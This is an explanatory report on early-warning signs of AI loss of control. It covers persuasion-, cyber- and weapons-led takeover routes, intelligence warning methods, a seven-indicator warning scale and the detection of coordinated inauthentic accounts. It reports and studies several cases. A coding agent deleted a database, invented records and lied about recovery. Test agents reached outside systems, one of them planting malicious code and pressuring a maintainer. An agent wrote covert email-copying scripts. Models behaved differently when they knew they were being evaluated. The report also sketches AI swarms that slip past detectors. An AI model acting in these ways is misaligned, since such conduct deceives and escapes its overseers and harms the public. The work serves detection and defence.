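# Warning signs of persuasion-led, cyber-led and weapons-led AI threats

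## Three routes and the traces each would leave

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer stop, correct or constrain an AI system. The fear that misalignment could lead to loss of control predates today's AI systems. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, begins with the mathematician I. J. Good. He wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The systems that now raise this concern are large language models and the agents that developers build on them. These agents plan, write code and use the internet, often without a person approving each step.

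A misaligned AI system that tried to gain power would leave traces. Researchers who study warning signs try to work out in advance what those traces would be, who could see them, and whether they would appear early enough for anyone to act.

### Degrees of loss of control

Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe a situation must be to qualify. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, has a stricter definition. AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). *The Loss of Control Playbook: Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben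 and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a real case in which a coding agent wiped an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers this case, but the expert report's does not because people regained control easily.

Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research read 130 works to find out what people usually mean by the term. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were detailed enough to estimate their economic cost. They compared these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun), and arrived at three grades.

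- *Deviation* is harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily, with losses below about $1.4 billion. The figure is an old US government threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, $1 billion in 2011, adjusted for inflation.
- *Bounded loss of control* is great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximal and permanent, as in human extinction. The other four belong here.

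No scenario fell under Deviation, and Stix and colleagues conclude that mishaps like the wiped database should not count as loss of control. The grades are useful, but they rest on weak measurement. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate on both axes, and their graph in effect ranks scenarios by cost. Persistence matters more for warning, because it determines how late people can step in and still limit the harm.

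### The routes step by step

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) sorted earlier proposals for danger thresholds and found that nearly all concerned chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion or autonomy. By autonomy he means a model's ability to build up resources without people in the loop. Weapons, cyber operations and persuasion are different routes to power, and a system would need some autonomy whichever route it took.

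On the persuasion-led route, a system gains power mainly by changing what people believe, want or are willing to do. It could begin with online accounts or its existing conversations with users, and keep whichever messages work. It would later need to recruit people for things software cannot do, such as renting a hall or standing for office. An outsider might first see accounts pushing the same line at the same time, then an organization whose founders and funders are hard to identify, and finally changes in votes or policy.

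*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a case of this kind. A misaligned AI would rather seize power directly but lacks the means, so it builds a religious, political or social movement to lower the risk of human opposition. It seeks a broad base because an alliance of a few key people would be fragile. In this scenario, followers would range from true believers to opportunists, as they have in other movements, with nothing like mass hypnosis. The trace would be hard to recognize because the speakers, organizers and donors would all be human, and outsiders would see what looked like one group of people winning an argument with another.

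In the cyber-led route, an AI system gains power mainly by breaking into computer systems and taking data, money or compute (the processing capacity, mostly on specialized chips, used to train and run AI models). It needs a way in, such as a stolen password or a software flaw, and it needs compute because every copy of it has to run on somebody's hardware. Once inside, it would widen its access, copy itself or start other agents, and only then use what it had gained. The network's owner could notice unusual logins and large outgoing transfers, and whoever pays for the chips could notice computing jobs that nobody authorized.

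The published scenario for this route starts at the end of that sequence. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organization, in which players take the part of the US president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world. A week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories, with no known motive. The players get no warning, because the break-ins, the copying and the use of other people's compute would all have happened before the first scene. Players remarked that the government could see little of this itself and would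 depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks.

On the weapons-led route, a system gains power mainly by making, obtaining or threatening to use weapons of mass harm. If it makes its own, the design work can stay inside a computer, where hardly anyone but the company running the model has records. Karnofsky pictures near-term AI systems as something like remote workers, able to converse, plan and write code but not to do tasks that require physical presence. To build the weapon, such a system has to buy materials and equipment and find people to use them. A supplier sees the order, a colleague or inspector might see the laboratory, and doctors see the first patients.

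Stix and colleagues reproduce a scenario of this type by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors. An AI secretly prepares a biological attack, then releases a highly contagious, lethal virus. Societies need months or years to develop, test and produce a vaccine, and the AI may use that time to release more viruses. Stix and colleagues put the cost at about $120 trillion, assuming that 25 to 35 percent of humanity dies and that each life is worth $50,000, and still grade the outcome Bounded. The scenario gives no details of the secret purchases and laboratory work, which is the only stage at which a warning sign could come in time to prevent the release.

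Each route leaves different traces because each needs something different from other people. Persuasion has to reach the public to work, so much of the material is publicly visible, but it is hard to tell apart from ordinary politics and advertising. Cyber intruders hide, and the traces they leave are in private logs. Weapons work requires buying goods from sellers, who can question the buyer.

| Route | What it needs | First visible trace | Who sees it first |
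|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion-led | Audiences and human helpers | Linked accounts pushing one message; recruits who cannot say who pays them | Online platforms; the recruits themselves |
| Cyber-led | Access to systems, and compute | Logins, transfers or chip use that no authorized work explains | Network owners, cloud providers, AI developers |
| Weapons-led | Materials, equipment and hands | An order that does not fit the customer | Suppliers, including firms that make DNA to order |

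Mostly these are private parties. A government would usually learn of the first trace only if one of them reported it.

### A person using AI, or an AI acting for itself

Everything in the table could result from misuse, in which a person directs an AI system towards a harmful end, as well as from autonomous action, in which the system pursues that end for itself. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company could use advanced AI to seize a country through weapons development, hacking, persuasion and strategic planning. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, says that the report's threat models "largely translate like-for-like" to a takeover by AI.

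The movement-building AI has a human counterpart in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario developed with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. An earlier version had a military coup. The author reasoned that an AI able to overpower an army with robots could probably manage something less heavy-handed, and replaced the coup with "gradual political ascension via persuasion".

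A misaligned AI and a human plotter using AI can leave identical first traces, because a phishing message, a rented server or an order for laboratory supplies does not show who wanted it. Tracing it to a person or an AI agent does not settle much either, since a misaligned system would recruit people and a human plotter would delegate to agents. The two cases differ in where the goal came from. The best evidence of that is the instructions the system received and the logs of its work, which its developer or operator may hold but outsiders normally do not. The plotters themselves may be wrong about whose goal the AI is pursuing. Forethought considers a coup whose leaders rely on an AI that only appears to serve them and later takes power itself.

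In the RAND exercise, players' responses depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. Players who suspected China regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move on Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks, and they saw no way to do both. The designers deliberately withheld who was responsible, so the runs are evidence of how much depends on attribution but provide little evidence of how hard attribution would be in practice. Players found some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

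### Capability tests and warning signs

A warning sign, or indicator, is an event that analysts name in advance because a threat would probably produce it. Its appearance suggests that the threat is under way. Much of what people offer as early warning of AI takeover is a different kind of evidence, such as capability tests, which show what a model could do.

Karnofsky's "tripwires" are capabilities, such as the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. He pairs them with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. For this tripwire, the model would coach an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. He writes that even a pass would leave a gap between success in a controlled environment and added risk in the world. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington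 think tank CSIS, recommends that tests of dangerous capabilities measure how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm. That would be a better test, but it still would not reveal whether anyone had started trying to cause that harm.

The campaign group PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory run TakeOverBench, a website that matches benchmark scores to four takeover scenarios, including persuasion and weapons of mass destruction. The site lists cyber-offence as a required capability for both of these, which suggests that a real case could combine routes. The launch post, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, presents the site as a gauge of how far away a takeover is, but the page for the persuasion scenario, *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, claims only that such scenarios become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities. A rising score doesn't indicate where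 or when a takeover attempt would happen, or what it would target.

Experiments on how models behave fall somewhere in between. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking in AI models, argues that loss of control takes both the capability and the propensity to use it. It cites agents that manipulated chess games they were losing to force a win, but distinguishes such acts in controlled settings from loss of control itself. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count laboratory behaviour as an indication, but on their warning scale of 0 to 5 it reaches only level 1 by itself, or level 2 if several research findings converge on the same indicator. That seems about right, because the experiments reveal an inclination under staged conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds too little evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and propensities would scale to loss of control.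 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, still judges current capabilities insufficient for loss of control, but notes growing evidence of capabilities that undermine control.

Evidence about what models can do changes how a warning sign should be interpreted. As long as no model can carry out an intrusion unaided, a strange login almost certainly has a person behind it. Once models can, the login could be the work of either a person or a model acting on its own.

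### Gradual loss of control

The three routes assume an AI system that sets out to follow one, but some researchers expect something less definite. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) survey the literature in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* and find views ranging from a sudden breakout from a developer's laboratory to a very gradual disempowerment of humanity as societies come to depend on AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think a gradual loss of control is more likely. They cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2019 described one future that ends "with a whimper", as people slowly lose the ability to compete with AI systems, and another that ends "with a bang", in a sudden breakdown.

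*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public data, also treats loss of control as a matter of degree, whereas older literature mostly treated it as a threshold. Stix and colleagues call it a "creeping problem" and say the moment when control is lost may be hard to identify, especially in advance. Their 12 scenarios cannot test this idea, because Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain. The closest scenario is a story by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell about an email assistant that makes its users a little more anxious and distrustful each year. It takes years for everyone to notice, and the makers did not intend the effect. This is also the only concrete scenario of human manipulation among the 12, and nobody in it is trying to gain power.

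Under the gradual view, warning signs are hardest to find where the loss is passive, meaning that people simply stop exercising meaningful oversight. Each step may then be lawful, documented and paid for, with no intrusion to detect and no unusual order to question. Other gradual versions leave more evidence. In the "accumulative" kind that Barrett and colleagues describe, threats and vulnerabilities build up until some trigger pushes them past a tipping point. The build-up could include compute that nobody can account for, or a movement that an AI system steers. The International AI Safety Report lists the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence, so there is little basis for saying which version is more probable. If the loss is passive, monitoring would have to measure dependence by tracking how many consequential decisions people still review and how many they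 could still take back.

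## How analysts turn signs into warnings

An unexplained login or an odd laboratory order can have many causes, so analysts need more than a list of warning signs to judge how worried to be when one appears. Intelligence agencies had the same problem during the Cold War, when a troop movement could be an exercise or the start of an invasion. They developed a method called indications and warning, in which analysts work out beforehand what preparations an attack would require, watch for them, and alert decision-makers when enough of them appear.

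### Where the method came from

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained how the United States missed the attack despite holding so much evidence of it. She called the clues to the real danger "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading ones "noise". In autumn 1941 American codebreakers read a message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu exactly where in the harbour the warships lay. The purpose is obvious in hindsight, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and much of the evidence pointed to South-East Asia. On the morning of the attack an army radar station in Hawaii picked up the incoming aircraft, and an officer took them for American bombers due from California.

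Cynthia Grabo worked from 1950 to 1975 for the Watch Committee, the US body responsible for warning of attack. She set out its methods in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972), which was secret at the time, and later in a shorter book, *Anticipating Surprise*. In her terms, an indicator is a step an enemy would probably take while preparing for war, and an indication is evidence that the enemy is taking it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply the same distinction to the behaviour of AI systems.

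### From hypotheses to a warning

Analysts start by listing possible explanations, at least one of which must be harmless. If a cloud provider finds rented servers running a language model for a customer who has no record of ordering them, an AI agent might be running copies of itself, a thief might have the customer's password, or an employee might have skipped the paperwork. Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, built a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses around such lists in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He thought analysts tend to settle on the most likely explanation and collect evidence for it, without noticing that most of that evidence fits other explanations equally well.

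Analysts then ask what each hypothesis would require. To keep copies of itself running, an agent would need the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a way to pay for computing time, and a way to send the copies instructions. A thief would need a way to turn computing time into money. The employee would need none of these and could explain the job if asked.

Analysts put the requirements that somebody could observe on the indicator list. Grabo drew her lists from logic and long historical precedent, the military doctrine of the country in question, and that country's behaviour in recent crises. The consultancy Proactive Worldwide, in 2019 slides based on a textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, advises placing candidate indicators on a rough timeline of the future event before ranking them. The timeline matters because a sign that appears a day before the harm is useless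 to anyone who needs a month to respond.

Each indicator needs a collector who has both access to the data and a reason to look. Later in 2026, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, reported that AI models under evaluation had reached the live systems of Indian organizations. According to The New Indian Express' *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, none of those organizations seemed to have noticed, and in every case the AI provider disclosed the incident after an internal review. India would have missed these signs if it had relied on the affected organizations to collect them.

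The collector also needs a baseline, the normal level and variation of whatever is being measured. A hundred failed logins in a morning may be normal for a bank but an emergency for a dental practice. Analysts then set a threshold, the distance from the baseline at which someone has to act. They should set it in advance, because it is easy to explain away a reading after it comes in. The Eurasia Review opinion piece *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes that control of a military system has failed when accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain an unauthorized action in the time available. This threshold is clear and requires no proof of what the system intended, but it gives a late warning because it is crossed only once control has been lost.

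*Business and Competitive Analysis* (Fleisher and Bensoussan, 2007) advises analysts to ask first who observed a reported sign, whether that person is trustworthy, and whether they were under stress at the time. Using Heuer's technique, the analyst then lists the hypotheses along the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, and judges how well each item fits each hypothesis. An item that fits all the hypotheses equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them. Heuer compared such an item to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. The analyst tries to reject hypotheses, and the most likely one is usually the one with the least evidence against it.

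A recent case shows why the grid is useful. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. The scripts could be evidence of a plot or a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads). OpenAI suspects the side effect but is uncertain, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. Comparing the agent with models that never had this training would be more informative than reading the scripts more closely.

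There is little evidence that Heuer's technique improves judgement. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a task with a known correct answer. The analysts who used it skipped some of its steps. The results on bias were mixed, and there were signs that the technique could make judgements less consistent. Listing the rival explanations still seems worthwhile, because analysts cannot test an explanation they haven't listed.

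The last step is to tell someone who can act. *Strategic Warning*, a CIA memorandum, includes both timely perception and effective communication to policy officials in its definition of warning. *On Warning*, a CIA essay, criticizes analysts who claim to have predicted a coup because they mentioned the possibility weeks or months earlier. Readers forget such reports, so they have not been effectively warned unless someone has told them recently and with enough emphasis. Davis (2003) argues that warning should be a responsibility of government as a whole, because intelligence analysts do not control the response.

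### How much one sign is worth

Diagnosticity is how much more probable a sign is under one explanation than under the others. With two explanations, threat and no threat, it is a ratio of two probabilities, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(sign, if there is a threat) ÷ P(sign, if there is no threat)

A ratio of 1 means that the sign carries no information. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when written in odds:

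odds of a threat after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The odds of a threat before the sign is seen come from the base rate, which is how often the threat is present among the cases examined. If threats are rare, even an excellent detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless cases. If 10,000 cases include one real threat, it will probably flag that one, along with about 100 harmless ones, so under 1 percent of its alarms are real.

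The formula gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 1, or 95, and the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them gives odds of about 1 to 105, or a probability of 0.94 percent. A threat is now about 94 times more probable than before the alarm, but the alarm is still very probably false.

When threats are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more threats. Catching every threat instead of 95 percent would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.94 to 0.99 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would raise it to almost half. Analysts should therefore put most of their effort into explaining harmless cases, which requires knowing the baseline well.

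If a second, different detector of the same quality flags the same case, the odds rise to about 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47 percent. A third raises it to nearly 99 percent. These figures hold only if the detectors err independently. Three alerts that all stem from one faulty log amount to one alert, and an analyst who multiplies the odds by the ratio three times will be far too confident.

An alarm with a 1 percent chance of being real can still deserve a response. A check is worth making if the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost, so at 1 percent the possible harm prevented must be more than 100 times the cost of the check. A phone call to a customer easily passes that test when the possible harm is a pandemic, but shutting down a data centre might not. It therefore makes sense to set several thresholds, with inexpensive checks at the lowest and public warnings only near the highest.

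### Why warnings fail

False alarms also make people stop listening to warnings, an effect the arithmetic leaves out. In spring 1973, Israel mobilized part of its forces after Egyptian military preparations, but no attack followed. When Egypt prepared again that autumn, Israeli intelligence judged war unlikely almost until the attack. American analysts did no better, and an official review quoted in Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* called their analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

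Warning fatigue is hard to measure in intelligence work because attacks are few, but tornadoes provide more data. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties across areas of the United States with different false-alarm records. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. People sheltering from a storm differ from ministers reading a brief, but the finding is some evidence that repeated false alarms lead people to discount later warnings.

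The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978) that no reform can remove the dilemma of where to set the threshold for a warning. If analysts lower it, they catch more attacks but send more false alarms, and people stop listening. If they raise it, they miss attacks. Betts placed much of the blame on decision-makers, who often receive adequate warning but do not believe it or do not want to pay for a response. Kilroy and Brooks, in *Strategic Warning and Anticipating Surprise*, cite him for the view that surprise is inevitable. This view is less gloomy if warnings can partly succeed. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes judging them on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, where a late warning that still allows people to limit the damage would fall somewhere in the middle.

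Waiting for certainty is dangerous because the evidence may not improve as an attack approaches. In *Strategic Warning: The Problem of Timing*, Grabo disputes the common assumption that it will, and that the best warning will therefore come in the final days or hours. An enemy may complete the visible preparations weeks ahead and then wait, leaving analysts with less to see just before the attack than they had a month earlier. Analysts may still know enough to say that an attack is likely, even if they cannot say when it will come.

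Long quiet periods can also weaken the institutions that watch for threats. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, two former US intelligence officials, argue America's capacity for strategic warning has deteriorated. According to The Cipher Brief's *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, they blame too much attention to current events, a decline in specialized training, and the abolition of key posts, including the national intelligence office for warning.

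### A warning scale for AI

In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the fullest attempt to apply the method to loss of control. They based their framework on four closed-door discussions with AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy experts between April and October 2025, along with interviews and two crisis exercises. The framework's seven indicators therefore rest on expert judgement about which behaviours matter, supported by examples, and nobody has measured their likelihood ratios.

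| Indicator | What the AI system does | What a monitor might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Missing or inconsistent reasoning records; invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Finds and exploits vulnerable users or weakly supervised settings | Behaviour that varies with how susceptible the user is |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs | Different outputs in tests and in real use |
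| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | A return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Seeks access, tools, data or human help beyond its limits | Odd network connections, permission requests or data transfers |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursues a goal other than the intended one | Success in training followed by failure in new settings |
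| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its alignment in use | Subtle declines in truthfulness; model changes missing from the logs |

The list comes with a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. The text refers to five levels rather than six, presumably because Level 0 is normal operation.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
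| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators in one system or context |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised; corrective measures fail; harm at scale |

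In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but that ability may start to break down at Level 4. A warning has to come by Level 3 to be of much use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues caution that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and AI systems may act too fast for people to contain them after detection.

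The criteria are hard to apply consistently. One of the paper's own examples is the coding assistant that wiped a production database, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues assign this case three indicators, namely deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case involved concealment and measurable harm, and it meets every Level 4 criterion in the table except "widespread", yet they describe it as isolated and quickly contained. The table has no rule for whether a level needs all of its criteria or only some. It also combines how common an incident is with how bad it is, which suits a slow build-up but would be a poor guide to a single sudden disaster.

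### The August 2026 judgement

In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level applied. After AI agents broke into outside computer systems during cyber tests that summer, the Institute for Security and Technology took a position. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), dated 6 August, assigns Level 2 to incidents reported by OpenAI and Hugging Face, by Anthropic, and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It does so because the behaviour had reached real systems outside the tests and because all the incidents involved the same indicator, unauthorized resource acquisition. The agents' actions seemed aimed at completing their assigned tasks, with no sign of a broader goal.

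The same facts could support other levels. The incidents began in evaluations, and Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in adversarial tests. In the British case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute finds three indicators in this case: unauthorized resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Two indicators in one system meet a criterion for Level 3, and three in one case meet a criterion for Level 4. The institute calls this the most concerning case but does not explain why it did not assign a higher level under those criteria.

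Level 2 is a reasonable summary of events in which people stopped the agents and little harm followed, but readers cannot derive that rating from the table. A warning scale should get different organizations to respond to the same facts in the same way, and this one allows estimates three levels apart.

It is unclear whether the institute still holds to Level 2. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (December 2026), Verma argues that AI developers quickly locked down their systems after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. If she is right, a steady level could reflect poor detection as easily as a stable risk.

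### How well the method fits AI

The framework classifies behaviours and ranks their severity, so it does not show which route to power a system might be taking. Manipulation and deception matter most for persuasion, and unauthorized resource acquisition covers much of the cyber-led route. No indicator is specific to weapons, so a firm that makes DNA to order could not use the list to check a suspicious purchase. The developer or operator of an AI system is best placed to see most of these behaviours, while the signs of each route are mainly visible to outsiders. The two kinds of evidence could still be used together. For example, if a developer reports that one of its models has been seeking resources without permission, a cloud provider should take an unexplained job from that model more seriously.

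A deeper problem is that Grabo's method assumed a human enemy. Two of her three sources for indicator lists were a country's doctrine and its recent behaviour, but a misaligned AI system has no published doctrine and may be only months old. Her third source, logic, still applies, because a system probably needs compute, money and people to do physical work, whatever its goal. Analysts also have an advantage that Grabo lacked, because they can run the same model thousands of times and observe what it does. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which its models gained access to real outside organizations. These were accidents during tests, so they don't provide a base rate for attempts to gain power.

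Analysts can't work out that base rate from past cases, because there has been no confirmed AI takeover attempt, yet their conclusions depend heavily on it. With the detector from the earlier example, which has a likelihood ratio of 95, an analyst who thinks one case in 10,000 is a real attempt will put the chance that an alarm is real at under 1 percent. An analyst who starts at one in 20 will put it at 83 percent, and both are reasoning correctly. A similar difference in starting estimates may help explain the disagreement over the summer's incidents, which the institute says commentators treated either with alarm or as trivial. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say the AI safety community largely saw an alignment crisis. They look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

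Defenders of the method can reply that nuclear warning has always lacked past attacks to learn from too, since no country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack. The United States and the Soviet Union still ran warning systems for decades. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the US system and appeared as a mass Soviet launch, and operators rejected it after checking satellites and radar. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more. In both cases, people relied on independent evidence or a clear idea of what an attack would look like, neither of which required a previous attack.

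The reply is correct but limited. Nuclear warning crews could measure their sensors against test launches, and AI developers can likewise stage simulated takeover attempts to see how many their monitors catch. Running the same monitors on ordinary work gives the false-alarm rate. Together, these rates give a likelihood ratio, but no exercise can supply the base rate. The comparison is also imperfect because an AI system may behave differently when it recognizes a test, while a missile flies much the same way in a test as in a war. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly less often when they knew they were being evaluated. A catch rate from staged attempts may therefore be wrong for real ones.

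Shared records of near misses would help fill the gap. In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a voluntary definition of "control incidents". These are significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight without instruction from an operator or an adversary. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that organizations should report such events in a common format, covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, how people contained it and what followed. To estimate rates, analysts would also need the number of uneventful runs, which only the companies running the agents can count.

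## Measuring coordinated shifts in public opinion

An AI system that tried to persuade the public would probably change two things people already measure, account behavior and public opinion. The accounts spreading its messages might behave too much alike, and opinion might shift for no obvious reason. Analysts need a separate detector for each, because a search for linked accounts can uncover a campaign that has persuaded nobody, and a poll can detect a real change in opinion without showing who caused it.

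### Accounts that behave too much alike

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts that act together while hiding who runs them or that they are linked. It is hard to spot by examining accounts one at a time. For example, it is unremarkable for one account to change its name, but a group of accounts that pass the same names around is unlikely to be doing so by chance. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* to introduce a general method for finding such groups.

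Investigators begin with a guess about what a campaign would do, such as promote a particular website. They collect posts and note whatever might give each account away, which could be its links, wording, hashtags, posting times or profile details. They then score every pair of accounts for similarity. Popular items should count for little, because thousands of strangers may mention the same celebrity. A common rule gives each item a weight of ln(N ÷ n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that shared the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 5,000 of them shared gets a weight of 0.7, and a link that only five shared gets 7.6. Multiplying these weights by how often an account shared each item gives a list of numbers, or vector, for that account. The similarity of accounts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

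similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 if the two accounts shared the same items in the same proportions, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Some high scores are accidents, so investigators need to know how many to expect by chance. They can estimate this by shuffling who shared what, while keeping each account as active and each item as popular as before, and counting the high scores in the shuffled data. Ten thousand accounts form almost 50 million pairs, so even if only one uncoordinated pair in 100,000 passes the cut-off by chance, investigators get about 500 false links. They therefore keep only the strongest links, identify the groups of accounts those links connect, and read what the groups posted. Pacheco and colleagues recommend this manual check because a group may be neither automated nor malicious.

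Researchers applied the method to 54 million records of Twitter account names and found 7,879 accounts that had shared names with others. One cluster of six accounts rotated seven names, some of which seemed to belong to supporters of Donald Trump and others to his opponents. The accounts were apparently posing as political fundraisers to take money from both sides, so an analyst watching for political manipulation would have found real coordination with a financial motive.

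The cut-off for treating accounts as coordinated is partly arbitrary. In *Socio-Linguistic Characteristics of Coordinated Inauthentic Accounts* (2023), researchers used the most similar 0.5 percent of active accounts. A second test, based on posting times, required a similarity above 0.99, a figure they described as arbitrary, though other choices gave similar results. In *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024), a study of discussion before the 2024 US election, a strict filter left just 34 accounts. The researchers checked which websites these accounts promoted only after the filter had selected them, and found that the sites were suspicious too. This is good evidence that the 34 accounts were a real operation, but it doesn't show how many others the filter missed. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) avoids a single cut-off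 by looking for groups at every level of similarity, but someone else must then decide which level warrants an investigation.

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) explains that all these methods assume genuine users act independently. Genuine users often don't, because trade unions and fan clubs give their members wording to post, and a big news story sends many people to the same few links within minutes.

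### Accounts that no longer look alike

The opposite failure is to miss a coordinated group because its members appear independent. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes how AI could produce such a group. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms. Older botnets copied and pasted, so their accounts matched, whereas each agent in a swarm could have its own slang, profile picture and posting rhythm.

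Detectors have improved too. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) matched posts with equivalent meanings as well as near-identical wording, so simple paraphrasing would not evade detection. But accounts in a swarm can argue for the same conclusion in different ways. One can object to a new law because of its cost while another tells a story about a grandmother, and their posts share only a conclusion that millions of people hold. The accounts can also distort the statistics by coordinating at random with unrelated users, a tactic that *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) considers.

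Schroeder and colleagues present much of this as a projection, and they did not test how many swarms current detectors would catch. They recommend measuring this by running simulated swarms on artificial social networks, but the results would only cover tactics that the designers had thought of.

The nearest thing to a field test is an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran from November 2024 to March 2025, without the consent of most of its subjects. They used AI accounts to comment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds. According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner after a random delay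 of at least ten minutes. In one version, the models were also given the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments.

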